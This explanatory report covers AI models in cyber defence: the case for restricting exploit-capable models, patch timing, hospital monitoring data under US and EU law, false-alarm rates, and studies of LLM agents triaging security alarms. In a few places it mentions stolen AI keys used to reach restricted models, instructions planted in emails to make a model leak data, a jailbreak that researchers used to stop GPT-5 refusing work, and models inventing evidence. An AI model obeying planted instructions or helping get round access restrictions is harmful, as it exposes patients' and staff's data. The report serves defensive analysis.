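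Attackers moved quickly but achieved less than many people feared. By the morning of 26 October, researchers in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts to use the PHP flaws. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no widespread compromise at that point. Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) later reported that hackers linked to China had taken control of 25 servers by combining the PHP flaws with a Linux flaw.

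The head start helped here, because a patch was ready before most attackers knew about the flaws. The damage may also have been limited partly because attackers lacked the best models for building exploits. But each attack had to match the server's exact set-up, which would have slowed them anyway. That difficulty may not last, since the security firm Trail of Bits says it has an unpublished exploit that works reliably on standard installations.

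### A five-month lead, worked through

Suppose defenders get a model five months before attackers have an equal one. They take one month to find a flaw and two months to repair it, and then 20% of all users install the repair each month. When attackers get their model, the repair has been available for two months and 60% of users are still exposed.

| Change to the example | Users protected when the lead ends |
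|---|---|
| No change | 40% |
| Find the flaw in half the time | 50% |
| Repair it in half the time | 60% |
| Install the repair in half the time | 80% |
| Shorten the lead to four months | 20% |
| Lengthen the lead to seven months | 80% |

The delay in installing updates matters most. Halving it protects as many users as two extra months of lead would. It may also be easier, because the hosting companies in IPinfo's study updated nearly all their customers' sites in two days. On the self-managed servers, more than half of the updates made in the first two weeks came in the first two days. If owners who don't update in those two days tend not to update at all, another month will not help much.

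The example also overstates the defenders' head start. Developers publish the repair after three months, when nobody has installed it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw without waiting the full five months. Restricting the strongest models can still make the exploit harder to build, but it can no longer hide the flaw. A company that wants to protect users could therefore do more by helping them update quickly than by holding its model back for longer.

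Fast updates have risks too. IPinfo cites the US Director of National Intelligence, who said in November that patching had kept some systems from restarting during an outage of the NSA's internal network. A hospital can reasonably let a hosting company update its appointments website automatically but still want to test patches before installing them on ward equipment.

Some of that equipment may never get a patch. The networking software that Forescout tested is used in medical devices and industrial machinery, and some of the affected products no longer have a manufacturer to repair them. Even a very long lead would not get those products fixed, so the hospital would have to replace them or isolate them from the rest of its network.

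### Keeping the model and its findings secret

Restricting a model to approved users can fail if an attacker gets into one of their accounts. Attackers have already stolen AI keys from paying customers and posed as security testers, as in the ShinyHunters and 2025 espionage cases. Neither case shows how often outsiders reach a restricted model, but a vetted organisation's keys can be stolen in the same way. Each additional organisation gives thieves another target, so admitting more defenders somewhat weakens the restriction.

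Attackers can also learn what the model has found without using it, which seems to have happened with PHP. Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker found out about them. On 20 October a post on a hacker forum mentioned details of the flaws, and the Foundation released the patch a day early (Adam and Volz, 2026, *What is PHP?*). *Lack of staff and funding* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) adds that the security firm Chainguard accidentally broke the agreed period of secrecy.

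The secret had apparently held for most of the two months, and the patch was almost ready when the secret leaked. The thousands of unrepaired flaws in Anthropic's ledger are a bigger worry, because many maintainers will have to keep them secret for much longer. Anthropic's policy refers to publishing flaws after 90 days, with exceptions, and Garrity found that ten had already passed that limit in June. Publishing them before a repair exists would help attackers, but waiting leaves users unaware that they are at risk.

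### The case for wider release

Restrictions keep out honest defenders as well as criminals. Clubic reports that even ENISA needed months of effort to get access to OpenAI's models, and a small software company has much less influence. Attackers can avoid the filters by using open models, as Dagher and Xiao argue in Mint. If those models are about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, withholding that ability now hurts defenders more than attackers. The argument is weaker for building exploits, where open models still seem to be well behind.

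One reply is that defenders can benefit from a restricted model without using it themselves. Pancake got his 372 reports by applying to a scanning service that Anthropic opened to open-source projects in October. Anthropic ran the model, and he received the findings and instructions for reproducing each flaw. This would suit many small projects if they also got help with repairs. It would be less useful to a company that doesn't want to show Anthropic its private code, or to a hospital that needs to investigate a break-in on its own network.

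Restrictions also concentrate power. A few American companies now know about thousands of unfixed flaws in other people's software, and the US government can cut off foreign users, as it did in June. Vincent Strubel, head of France's cyber security agency, told Clubic that French security certification for cloud services can guard against a supplier's "kill switch" but cannot guarantee access to technology that a government has barred from export.

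Selling Mythos 5 to everyone would still leave defenders dependent on Anthropic, which could switch it off. Releasing its weights would end that dependence, but it would also give criminals the same exploit-building abilities as defenders. Having more suppliers in more countries would be a safer way to reduce the dependence, although it would take longer.

As a compromise, Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cyber risk, and at first limited the model's exploit features to vetted partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable security models. A temporary limit makes sense if the danger is greatest before the important repairs are ready. But many of the repairs in Anthropic's ledger are going slowly, so a fixed date would be a poor guide to when they will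 be ready.

The evidence best supports giving defenders broad access to AI for finding and repairing flaws, but restricting its use for building exploits as long as open models lag behind. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos roughly follows this approach. If Anthropic's June forecast is right, many rivals will match Mythos Preview by next June. At the rate recorded in Anthropic's ledger this autumn, most of the 4,866 flaws waiting with maintainers will still be waiting when those models arrive.

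## What data may an AI security system read, keep and share?

A system that searches source code for flaws may never read a patient's name, but one that monitors a hospital's network reads records about nearly all the hospital's staff and patients. It sends some of these records to the security firm and the AI company. The hospital decides what the system may read, within the limits of privacy law, but has less control over the records once they have been sent.

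### What the system could see

| Data | What they add to detection | What they reveal about people |
|---|---|---|
| Connection records (which computer contacted which address, when, and how much it sent) | Unusual transfers and contact with known criminal servers | Websites that staff visit, including ones about health or trade unions |
| Logins | Stolen passwords, odd hours, impossible locations | Working hours, absences and whereabouts |
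| Email content | Fraudulent messages, often an attacker's first step | Private conversations, diagnoses, complaints |
| Files | Hidden malware, or ransomware at work | Anything staff have saved, from payroll to legal advice |
| Patient records | Little beyond what the log of who opened them shows | Illnesses, medication, family circumstances |
| Source code and settings | Flaws and badly configured machines | Little about people, but a lot about how to break in |
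| Passwords and keys | Whether a password has leaked | Everything the accounts protect |

If a hospital ward computer sends a large amount of data to an unfamiliar address at 3 a.m., encryption probably hides what it sent, but the access log shows whether anyone opened hundreds of patient records just beforehand. If nobody did, and the address belongs to the maker of the heart monitors, the transfer is probably maintenance data. The security system can reach that conclusion without reading any patient records. If there was a theft, someone may need to read the records later to work out whose data was taken.

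This is a good reason to let the system read activity records by default and content only as an exception. Activity records are still sensitive, since a year of login records can show when a nurse was ill.

Language models also make existing permissions more powerful. A traditional email filter only looks for malicious links. A manager could use a model with the same access to find out which employees have been discussing a strike. An attacker can also write instructions into an email to try to make the model send out private data. The hospital therefore has to consider what the system can read together with where it can send data.

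### American law

The Wiretap Act generally makes it a crime to intercept other people's communications, but it has exceptions that network operators have long relied on. A communications provider, which can include a hospital that runs its own email, may intercept messages when this is necessary to protect its rights or property. Interception is also generally lawful if one party to the communication has consented, so employers often ask staff to accept monitoring when they log in. The Stored Communications Act lets an email provider look at messages already stored on its service.

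These exceptions may not always apply. A court might not accept that protecting the network requires reading every message indefinitely. California and several other states also require the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation, and a patient who emails a nurse hasn't agreed to monitoring on a login screen.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA) removes much of this doubt. Its text, in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, allows a private organisation to monitor its own systems for cybersecurity purposes "notwithstanding any other provision of law". It may also monitor another organisation's systems with written consent, which the security firm would need from the hospital. The definition of "monitor", in the 2018 edition of the code on Justia, includes acquiring, scanning or possessing information on a system,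 which could cover everything in the table. But the Act authorises monitoring only for security, so it would not protect a hospital that used the login records to find out which nurses arrive late.

The Act also lets organisations share "cyber threat indicators", such as an attacker's address or method, with each other and with the government. Before sharing one, an organisation must check it for personal information not directly related to the threat, or use software to remove it. This duty covers only information that the organisation knows, at the time, to identify a specific person. If a hospital doesn't notice a patient's name in a 10,000-line log, it may share the log without breaking the rule. An AI system could find such names in seconds, and the hospital would then have to remove them.

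Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over monitoring or sharing that complies with the Act. The Act also authorises organisations to operate defensive measures, meaning steps that block or limit an attack, but its liability section, also on govinfo, does not cover them. The hospital therefore lacks this protection when its system cuts off a computer. The Act also leaves existing contracts in place, so a security firm that promised to keep the hospital's logs to itself should not assume that it may share them. Nobody has a duty to share, and federal agencies may not make sharing a condition of a grant or contract.

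In early December 2026, CISA 2015 was in force only until 11 December, under a stopgap bill described in DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). The law first expired in September 2025, and Congress has since revived it through short extensions. The House's defence bill would renew it through 2035 and add definitions for AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that on 3 December Senate leaders were still negotiating a package that might include the defence bill. A long renewal has been hard to get because Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants it to include a ban on government pressure over social media posts, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing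 law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

Ordinary monitoring would still be legal after a lapse, but the hospital would have to rely on the older exceptions and would face a greater risk of being sued. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" under the short extensions, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations new to sharing. A hospital with a small security team could easily be one of them.

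American hospitals must also follow HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. If the security firm and the AI company handle patient information for the hospital, each generally has to sign a contract to protect it. The hospital should normally give them only the information they need.

### European law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation needs a legal basis for any use of personal data. For network security the usual basis is legitimate interests, which applies only if the organisation has a genuine interest, the processing is necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Recital 49, an explanatory passage in the regulation, helps with the first condition by recognising network security as a legitimate interest when the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Its examples include preventing unauthorised access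 and stopping malicious code.

A private clinic in Lyon could rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis for the monitoring. A public hospital there would probably have to rely on its public task or a legal duty instead, because the GDPR does not let public authorities use legitimate interests for their official tasks. It would still have to show that the monitoring was necessary.

Necessity is the hardest test to pass for the more intrusive kinds of data. If the access log would reveal a theft as well as the patient records would, the system does not need to read the records. Data minimisation applies the same reasoning to each item the hospital collects, and a related rule limits how long the hospital may keep it. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, generally recommends keeping access logs for six months to a year. Health data need a further justification under Article 9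 of the GDPR, and recital 49 does not provide one.

Staff have some privacy protection even on an employer's equipment. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. The court said judges should ask whether the employer gave advance warning, how intrusive the monitoring was, what justified it and whether a milder method would have worked. The hospital in Lyon would generally also have to consult staff representatives before introducing the system.

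Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Suspending a nurse's account for a week, so that she cannot work, might count, but disconnecting a laptop for ten minutes rarely would. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. Having a manager approve every alarm without reading it may therefore not be enough to satisfy the rule.

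The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the most relevant one, logs in which codes replace names would not count as personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people in them. The Court of Justice had taken a similar view that September. The change would make it easier to send coded logs to an AI company, but they would remain personal data for the hospital, which can match the codes to names. Unless lawmakers adopt the amendment, the cautious course is to treat coded logs as personal data wherever they go.

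### What the AI company keeps

When the security firm's service sends the model a query about a suspicious event, the query includes parts of the hospital's logs. The answer may be even more sensitive because it contains conclusions, such as which server lacks a patch or which account has too much access. Anyone who stole a month of answers would have a list of the hospital's weaknesses.

Retention terms differ between products and change often. Under their standard terms in 2025, OpenAI kept developers' prompts and answers for up to 30 days to check for misuse, and Anthropic generally deleted those of commercial customers within 30 days. If Anthropic flagged an exchange as breaking its rules, it could keep the exchange for up to two years and the attached safety scores for up to seven. At OpenAI, authorised employees and outside contractors could read stored data when investigating abuse.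 Neither company trained its models on business customers' data by default. Both offered some customers "zero data retention", under which they did not store prompts and answers after responding.

The longer retention period for flagged exchanges could affect a hospital more than most customers. Records of a real break-in contain many attack commands, which classifiers are built to detect, so the hospital's most sensitive exchanges are the most likely to be kept for two years.

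A provider that has removed some of a model's safeguards for vetted customers depends more on watching how they use it, so it has good reason to refuse zero retention. The hospital should ask for the written terms of the exact tier and product its security firm uses, and ask whether the AI company or a cloud company reselling the model holds the records.

Keeping records helps catch attackers. The hackers linked to ShinyHunters used one stolen AI key for about three weeks. A provider with 30 days of records could reconstruct everything they did and warn the victims. With seven days of records, it would have lost the first two weeks, and with none, it would have known little more than how heavily someone had used the key.

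One compromise would be to delete the text quickly but keep the account, the time and the classifier's score for longer. This would work against crude misuse but much less well against a campaign like the 2025 espionage operation, because an investigator would need the text to see how the attackers' ordinary-looking tasks fitted together. Keeping text for thirty days, and longer only after a person has confirmed the suspicion, seems a reasonable condition of access to a model that can write exploits. The hospital has a stronger case for zero retention when a system only reads logs and raises alarms.

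A court can also override a promise to delete data. In May 2025, an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because the New York Times was suing it over copyright. The order did not cover developers with zero-retention agreements, and OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. An unrelated lawsuit could likewise prevent a hospital's logs from being deleted.

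Training a model on data calls for a stricter rule than storing it, because what the model learns from a log is hard to remove, even after the company deletes the log. The hospital should refuse by default to let the provider train on its data. It could still donate examples of attacks, with names and internal addresses removed, to help the provider improve its classifiers.

### What reaches the government

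Executive Order 14409 gave the US Treasury 30 days to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", a central place to collect and sort reports of software flaws. The White House announced it on 14 July 2026 under the name Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that it was already operating inside the Treasury. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, its tasks are to coordinate who scans which software, confirm the flaws found and set priorities for repairs.

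Suppose AI systems at ten hospitals find the same flaw in a patient-record program. Gold Eagle is meant to confirm the flaw, merge the ten reports and tell the program's maker. It does so through VINCE, a reporting platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a September 2026 briefing by the law firm Wiley. This could spare maintainers some of the duplicate and mistaken reports they now sort through themselves. A useful report needs the program's name, its version and the steps that trigger the flaw. The hospital can leave out its own name, its logs and any list of its unpatched machines.

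When the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate work on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown, but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the initiative mainly coordinates and does not order companies to repair anything.

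The legal risks of reporting are also unclear. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that the order does not address whether the public could request the reports under freedom of information law, or whether regulators could use them against the sender. CISA 2015 may partly resolve this. Its definition of a threat indicator includes security vulnerabilities. It bars governments from using shared indicators to regulate an organisation's lawful activities, although they may use them to inform new security rules. It also requires inspectors general to report every two years on how agencies have used the data and on any personal information that organisations shared by mistake.

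However, these protections depend on the hospital following the Act's procedures and on Congress keeping the Act in force. The government seems to regard the problem as unsolved, since its AI task force discussed on 12 November how infrastructure operators could report weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Until that is settled, an American hospital would be wise to report flaws in other companies' products but get legal advice before describing its own failings.

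The hospital in Lyon would normally deal with French authorities instead. The EU's NIS2 directive requires important organisations to report significant incidents and encourages them to share threat information, but the GDPR still applies to any personal data they report or share.

### Ways to expose less

The experts GAO consulted named both data privacy and insufficient data sharing as problems for defenders. Measures that help with one can make the other worse, so the hospital has to ask how much each privacy measure would reduce detection.

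Local processing protects the most data. The hospital or its security firm can run an open-weight model on its own computers, as Hugging Face did after its break-in, though that model would be somewhat weaker. It can also use a small local model to filter what it sends to an AI company. Suppose the hospital produces 10 million log entries a day. If it sent them all to a company that kept them for 30 days, the company would hold 300 million at any time. If a local filter forwarded one in a thousand, the company would hold 300,000, and cutting retention to seven days would reduce that to 70,000. But the stronger model never receives what the filter discards, which might include an intruder's inconspicuous first login.

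Replacing names with codes weakens detection less if a hospital does it carefully. Each person must keep the same code, or the model cannot connect Monday's odd login with Thursday's large download. The code should also show the person's job, because a login that is normal for a network administrator may be alarming for a payroll clerk. Outside internet addresses usually have to stay uncoded, since defenders compare them with lists of known attackers. Codes protect privacy poorly in emails and medical notes, where a few details can identify someone without a name.

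Narrow permissions limit how much a thief could take through the system's own account, but they also hide some evidence of attacks from the system. If it cannot read email, it may miss the fraudulent message that let the intruder in and notice only the strange logins that follow. The hospital can reduce this problem by having a separate, local email filter send the system warnings without the messages themselves.

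Deleting logs quickly makes slow attacks harder to investigate. In the break-ins that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2024, the median intruder had been inside for 11 days before anyone noticed. If the hospital kept logs for only seven days, it would lose the start of more than half of such cases. It makes more sense for the hospital to keep the logs for months and the AI company to keep them for days.

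Finally, the hospital can record everything the AI system reads or sends, and store that record where neither the system nor its ordinary administrators can change it. An auditor can then find misuse afterwards, though the log does not restrict the system's access to data. Logging does not reduce what the system can detect, but the log is another sensitive record to protect.

### The hospital's permissions

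The following rules would suit a hospital that wants continuous monitoring from a hosted model. The hospital keeps its logs for up to a year. The AI company keeps what it receives for at most 30 days and does not train on it. In an emergency, the head of IT security can widen a permission for 24 hours, and a senior privacy officer reviews the decision afterwards. GAO's policy options also include a senior privacy officer.

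| Data | What the system may read | What may go to the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Connection records | All of them, continuously | Suspicious entries, with codes for the hospital's computers |
| Logins | All of them, continuously | Suspicious entries, with codes and job roles instead of names |
| Email | Warnings from the local filter; full messages only when staff report them | Reported messages, with names and patient details removed |
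| Files | Names, types and changes; contents only during an investigation | Suspected malware, but no documents |
| Patient records | The log of who opened them, never the contents | Suspicious entries from that log, with codes for staff and patients |
| Source code and settings | Read-only copies, during planned scans | The code being scanned, with passwords removed |
| Passwords and keys | None; a separate local tool checks for leaks | Nothing |

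## How does a system tell an attack from ordinary activity?

At 3 a.m., someone signs in to the hospital's network with an administrator's password and opens a file server. The login record looks the same whether the administrator is installing an update or a thief has stolen her password, but the monitoring service has to decide whether to raise an alarm. Detection systems use three main methods for this, and each tends to produce a different kind of mistake.

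### Three methods

One method compares activity with known attacks. Security staff write rules, such as one that raises an alarm when a computer contacts a server that criminals are known to use. Rules work quickly, and an analyst can usually see why one raised an alarm. However, they miss attacks that nobody has described yet, and a thief with a valid password may not break any rule.

Rules also fire on harmless activity that matches them. A broader rule catches more versions of an attack, but *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, found that broad rules significantly increased analysts' workload. So did rules that repeated the same alarm or did not separate successful attacks from failed ones. The researchers applied their advice on rule design at a working security centre and reduced the workload without losing coverage.

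Anomaly detection learns what is usual for a person or computer and flags departures from it. In 1980 James Anderson suggested that someone using another person's account might be detected if they used it at odd hours or unusually often, or accessed data in unusual amounts or patterns. This method can catch someone using a stolen password even when no rule applies. But it also flags a nurse covering a colleague's shift, and it can miss an intruder who copies a few files a day during office hours. If an intruder was already inside while the system was learning, the system may treat the intrusion as normal.

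*Outside the Closed World* (2010), by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, explains that machine learning works best at recognising things similar to its training examples, whereas anomaly detection requires it to recognise attacks it has never encountered. Network traffic also varies so much that harmless oddities appear constantly. A system can correctly flag unusual activity, but someone still has to work out whether it is hostile. Sommer and Paxson therefore advise designers to look for a specific threat instead of anything out of the ordinary.

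A third method uses language models, which usually start with an alarm from one of the other two and look for context. For the 3 a.m. login, a model might check where the connection came from, whether someone had tried several wrong passwords first, and what the account did next. It then closes the alarm or passes it to an analyst with a written explanation. A model can stop searching too early, misread what it finds or invent evidence. Attackers can also plant misleading text in the emails, logs and files it reads.

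### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are so rare compared with ordinary activity that most alarms are false even when the error rate is very low. Suppose the hospital's network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious, and the detection system catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

It therefore catches 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 malicious events and wrongly flags 0.001 × 999,990, or about 1,000, ordinary ones. That makes about 1,010 alarms, of which about 10 are real:

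Precision = 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

The system classifies 99.9% of events correctly, yet about 99% of its alarms are false. If each alarm took an analyst ten minutes to check, the hospital would need 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts to get through one day's alarms.

Catching every malicious event would barely improve precision, because it would add only 0.1 real alarms a day on average. Reducing the false-positive rate, the share of ordinary events that the system wrongly flags, helps much more:

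| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 91% |

For half the alarms to be real, the system can wrongly flag only about one ordinary event in 100,000.

Axelsson (1999) reached a similar figure in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a test. Axelsson imagined a small organisation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving ten records. Even if its system caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He doubted that even rule-based systems could achieve that while still catching most attacks. He also expected staff to learn to ignore a system that was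 usually wrong.

The calculation treats each event separately, but the ten malicious events may all belong to one break-in, and catching one of them may be enough. A stricter system that catches only 30% of malicious events would still have a 97% chance of catching at least one of the ten if its misses were independent. They often aren't, because an attacker who can avoid a rule once can probably avoid it again.

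A second check also helps if it uses different evidence. If it confirmed 99% of the real alarms and wrongly confirmed only 1% of the false ones, the hospital's 1,010 alarms would fall to about 20, half of them real. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) similarly combined many weak signals at a company with more than 50,000 employees. They detected all 592 attacks in their evaluation, with only two false positives. High precision is therefore possible, although an evaluation on a live network can only count attacks that someone has identified.

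### Precision in real security centres

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied the alarms at a working security centre. Only about 0.01% of the centre's daily alarms were linked to true attacks, according to Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. At that rate, about two of every 20,000 alarms would be linked to true attacks.

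*CORTEX* (2025), which presents a system for sorting alarms, cites research in which the share of false alarms approached 99%, but also industry reports that put it much lower, at 40–45%.

The estimates differ partly because people count different things as false alarms. If a criminal scans the hospital's website and fails to get in, the alarm is correct but may need no response. A rule might correctly flag an outdated program that the hospital keeps because an old X-ray machine needs it. Analysts call this a benign trigger, because the rule worked but the activity was legitimate. A seller who counts both cases as real alarms can advertise a much higher precision than one who counts neither, so the hospital should ask sellers how they count them.

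Rare attacks are hard for people to spot too. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes earlier research in which people became worse at detecting malicious emails as the emails became rarer. In another experiment, knowing the particular network improved decisions more than general expertise did. A highly skilled analyst at the hospital's security firm may not know that the heart monitors send maintenance data at night. Under heavy workloads, analysts also start suppressing whole classes of alarms or checking only those that the software rates as severe, which can let attacks go unnoticed.

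### How well language models investigate alarms

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most detailed tests. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 investigate 1,247 alarms, 225 of which came from attacks. The model could search the surrounding logs, then had to close each alarm or pass it to an analyst.

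The researchers compared five common ways of organising the model's work, and each missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alarms. The simplest, in which the model made a few searches and then decided, missed the fewest. Asking the model to review its own decision made the results worse. One form of review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong.

Many mistakes followed searches that found nothing, though an empty search may only mean that the model looked in the wrong place. Under four of the five approaches, the model closed at least 88% of the attack alarms for which none of its searches returned any records.

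Tsegai and colleagues designed a system to address these problems. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a decision, and a second challenges the proposal without access to the first agent's private reasoning. A third makes the decision, and needs stronger evidence to close an alarm than to pass it on. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alarms, and 95% of the alarms it passed on came from attacks. It cost about 11 cents per alarm.

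This is a large improvement, but 220 of the 225 attack alarms came from two noisy kinds of website scanning. The new system missed four of the other five, which included attempts to gain higher privileges. Those five are too few to establish an error rate, but a hospital would care much more about them than about another website scan. On a second simulated network, the system caught 19 of 20 attack alarms.

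Attacks were also far more common in the test than in a real security centre. The new system wrongly passed on about 12 of 1,022 harmless alarms, or 1.2%. If a centre had 10,000 alarms and only one true attack, at the same error rate the system would send analysts about 117 harmless alarms along with the real one. Precision, the share of passed-on alarms that are real attacks, would fall from 95% to below 1%. The system would still be useful, because analysts would check about 118 alarms instead of 10,000. The comparison is rough, since the test counted scans as attacks and a working centre might class many of them as failed attempts.

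In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave models more help by including a recording of the relevant network traffic with each alarm. The models did well at sorting 135 alarms, but 55 of those were real attacks. They did worse on full investigations. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answered about 82% of the questions in an average scenario but completed only 8 of 25 scenarios without a mistake. GPT-5 completed 5, after the researchers used a jailbreak to stop it refusing some of the work.

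Some published results rest on very little data. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a language model correctly sorted all six invented alarms it was given. A system that judges only 80% of alarms correctly would get all six right about a quarter of the time.

Evidence from the companies that sell these tools needs separate treatment. In a 2023 trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot, 149 novice analysts worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate with the assistant. Ndichu and colleagues classify the trial as a vendor's evaluation of its own product, and note that it was unblinded and that nobody had independently replicated it. The trial measured how well the assistant helped people, not whether a model could safely close alarms alone.

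Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 main studies and concluded that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security work. Models newer than those tested may investigate better, since recent models did much better than older ones in Jajodia and colleagues' study. But a better model still cannot look up planned maintenance that nobody recorded.

One of GAO's policy options is to validate what AI security tools produce, both before and during use. The hospital could do this by rechecking a random sample of the alarms the model has closed, but this would rarely find rare mistakes. If one closed alarm in 10,000 hid an attack, rechecking 100 of them would give only a 1% chance of finding it. The hospital would learn more by having its security firm stage 100 harmless imitation attacks of different kinds and counting how many the system misses.

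### Four hard cases

Tsegai and colleagues say that account roles, approved maintenance and records of changes could help settle ambiguous alarms. If the hospital had scheduled an update for that night, an administrator's 3 a.m. login would probably be harmless. But administrators often make emergency repairs before doing the paperwork, and an intruder with an administrator's password might add a false entry to the schedule. To check, the analyst could phone the administrator on a number the hospital already has.

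An authorised tester's activity is technically an attack, so a rule that flags it is working correctly. The hospital could tell the security firm which computers the tester will use and when. It should not switch off alarms for the whole network during the test, because a real intruder could go unnoticed. Labelling the alarms the tester triggers would let analysts set them aside while still checking everything else.

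Suppose a whistleblower, a nurse, copies 200 incident reports to show a regulator that her ward is dangerously short of staff. The copying looks like theft, and she has deliberately not told her manager. More context may show that she doesn't usually do this, but it cannot reliably show why she did it. An investigation could also expose her to the people she wants to report.

European law generally bars retaliation against people who report wrongdoing through the proper channels. American health privacy law lets staff disclose patient information to an oversight agency if they believe in good faith that the hospital has acted unlawfully. A detection system cannot judge whether these protections apply, so the hospital should send such cases to a lawyer or privacy officer outside the nurse's line of management and withhold her name from her managers during the review. A thief could also claim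 to be a whistleblower, so the reviewer would still need to find out where the files went.

The hospital's own AI agent might open thousands of records at night to reschedule appointments, much faster than a person could. An automated attack would look similar. If the agent uses a clerk's account, the clerk may get the blame. Franks advises giving each agent its own identity, which would avoid that confusion.

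An agent's past behaviour is a poor guide to what is normal because a model update could change that behaviour overnight. The hospital could instead set written limits on which records the agent may open, how many, and where it may send data. Exceeding those limits would set off an alarm, even if an attacker had hijacked the agent and was using its identity.

### Who decides what is normal?

The maker of a detection product sets its default rules and decides how unusual something must be to raise an alarm. The hospital's security firm adjusts these settings, partly to keep its analysts' workload manageable. The hospital supplies the past records the system learns from. Analysts may also change the system by dismissing alarms, if it learns to ignore similar ones. The staff whose behaviour it measures usually have no say in these decisions.

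A system that learns mainly from the majority will tend to flag people who work differently. They may include night staff, people returning from long leave, and those who log in while visiting family abroad. Administrators are also likely to trigger alarms because their ordinary work involves powerful tools and many computers.

Suppose the hospital has 2,000 staff, of whom 100 work nights. On an average day, the system wrongly flags 0.1% of day staff and 1% of night staff. That is about two day workers and one night worker, so night staff account for about a third of the false alarms despite being only 5% of the staff. Over 200 shifts, a night worker would face two false alarms on average, while most day workers would face none.

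Being flagged more often can also make people look more suspicious than they are. If investigators examine night staff ten times as often as day staff, they will probably find more minor rule-breaking on the night shift, even if both groups break the rules equally often. The hospital might then take those findings as proof that the extra flags were justified.

Comparing night nurses with other night nurses would reduce the problem. It would help less with the hospital's only database administrator, who has no colleagues in a similar job. The hospital should also check which jobs and shifts get the most false alarms, and ask staff representatives about working patterns that the system might wrongly flag. Checking for bias against disabled staff or religious groups is harder, because the hospital would need sensitive information about employees' disabilities and religion.

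### Explanation and appeal

The hospital doesn't need to tell an employee about every alarm that an analyst closes within minutes. With 1,000 false alarms a day, such notices would cause a lot of worry and serve little purpose. But if the hospital suspends her account, tells her manager or opens a disciplinary inquiry, it should tell her what activity raised the alarm, which records the investigators read, who made the decision and how to challenge it. If telling her might help a real thief destroy evidence, the hospital could delay the notice, with a deadline approved by someone outside the security team.

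A useful explanation of an alarm gives the person flagged something specific to answer. If a hospital tells an employee that her account opened 412 patient records in 40 minutes and normally opens about 30 in a shift, she can explain that she was preparing a list for a vaccination campaign. She couldn't do that if the hospital gave her only an "anomaly score" of 0.93. The hospital can still keep the exact threshold for an alarm secret, since a thief who knew it could stay just below it.

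A language model can write a clear explanation that is wrong. Jajodia and colleagues found that some models made up answers without any evidence, so an analyst should check the explanation against the logs before anyone relies on it. Tsegai and colleagues' system keeps a permanent record of the evidence, the proposed decision and the challenge to it. Someone reviewing an appeal could use that record to see what the model missed, although the researchers have not yet tested how analysts use it.

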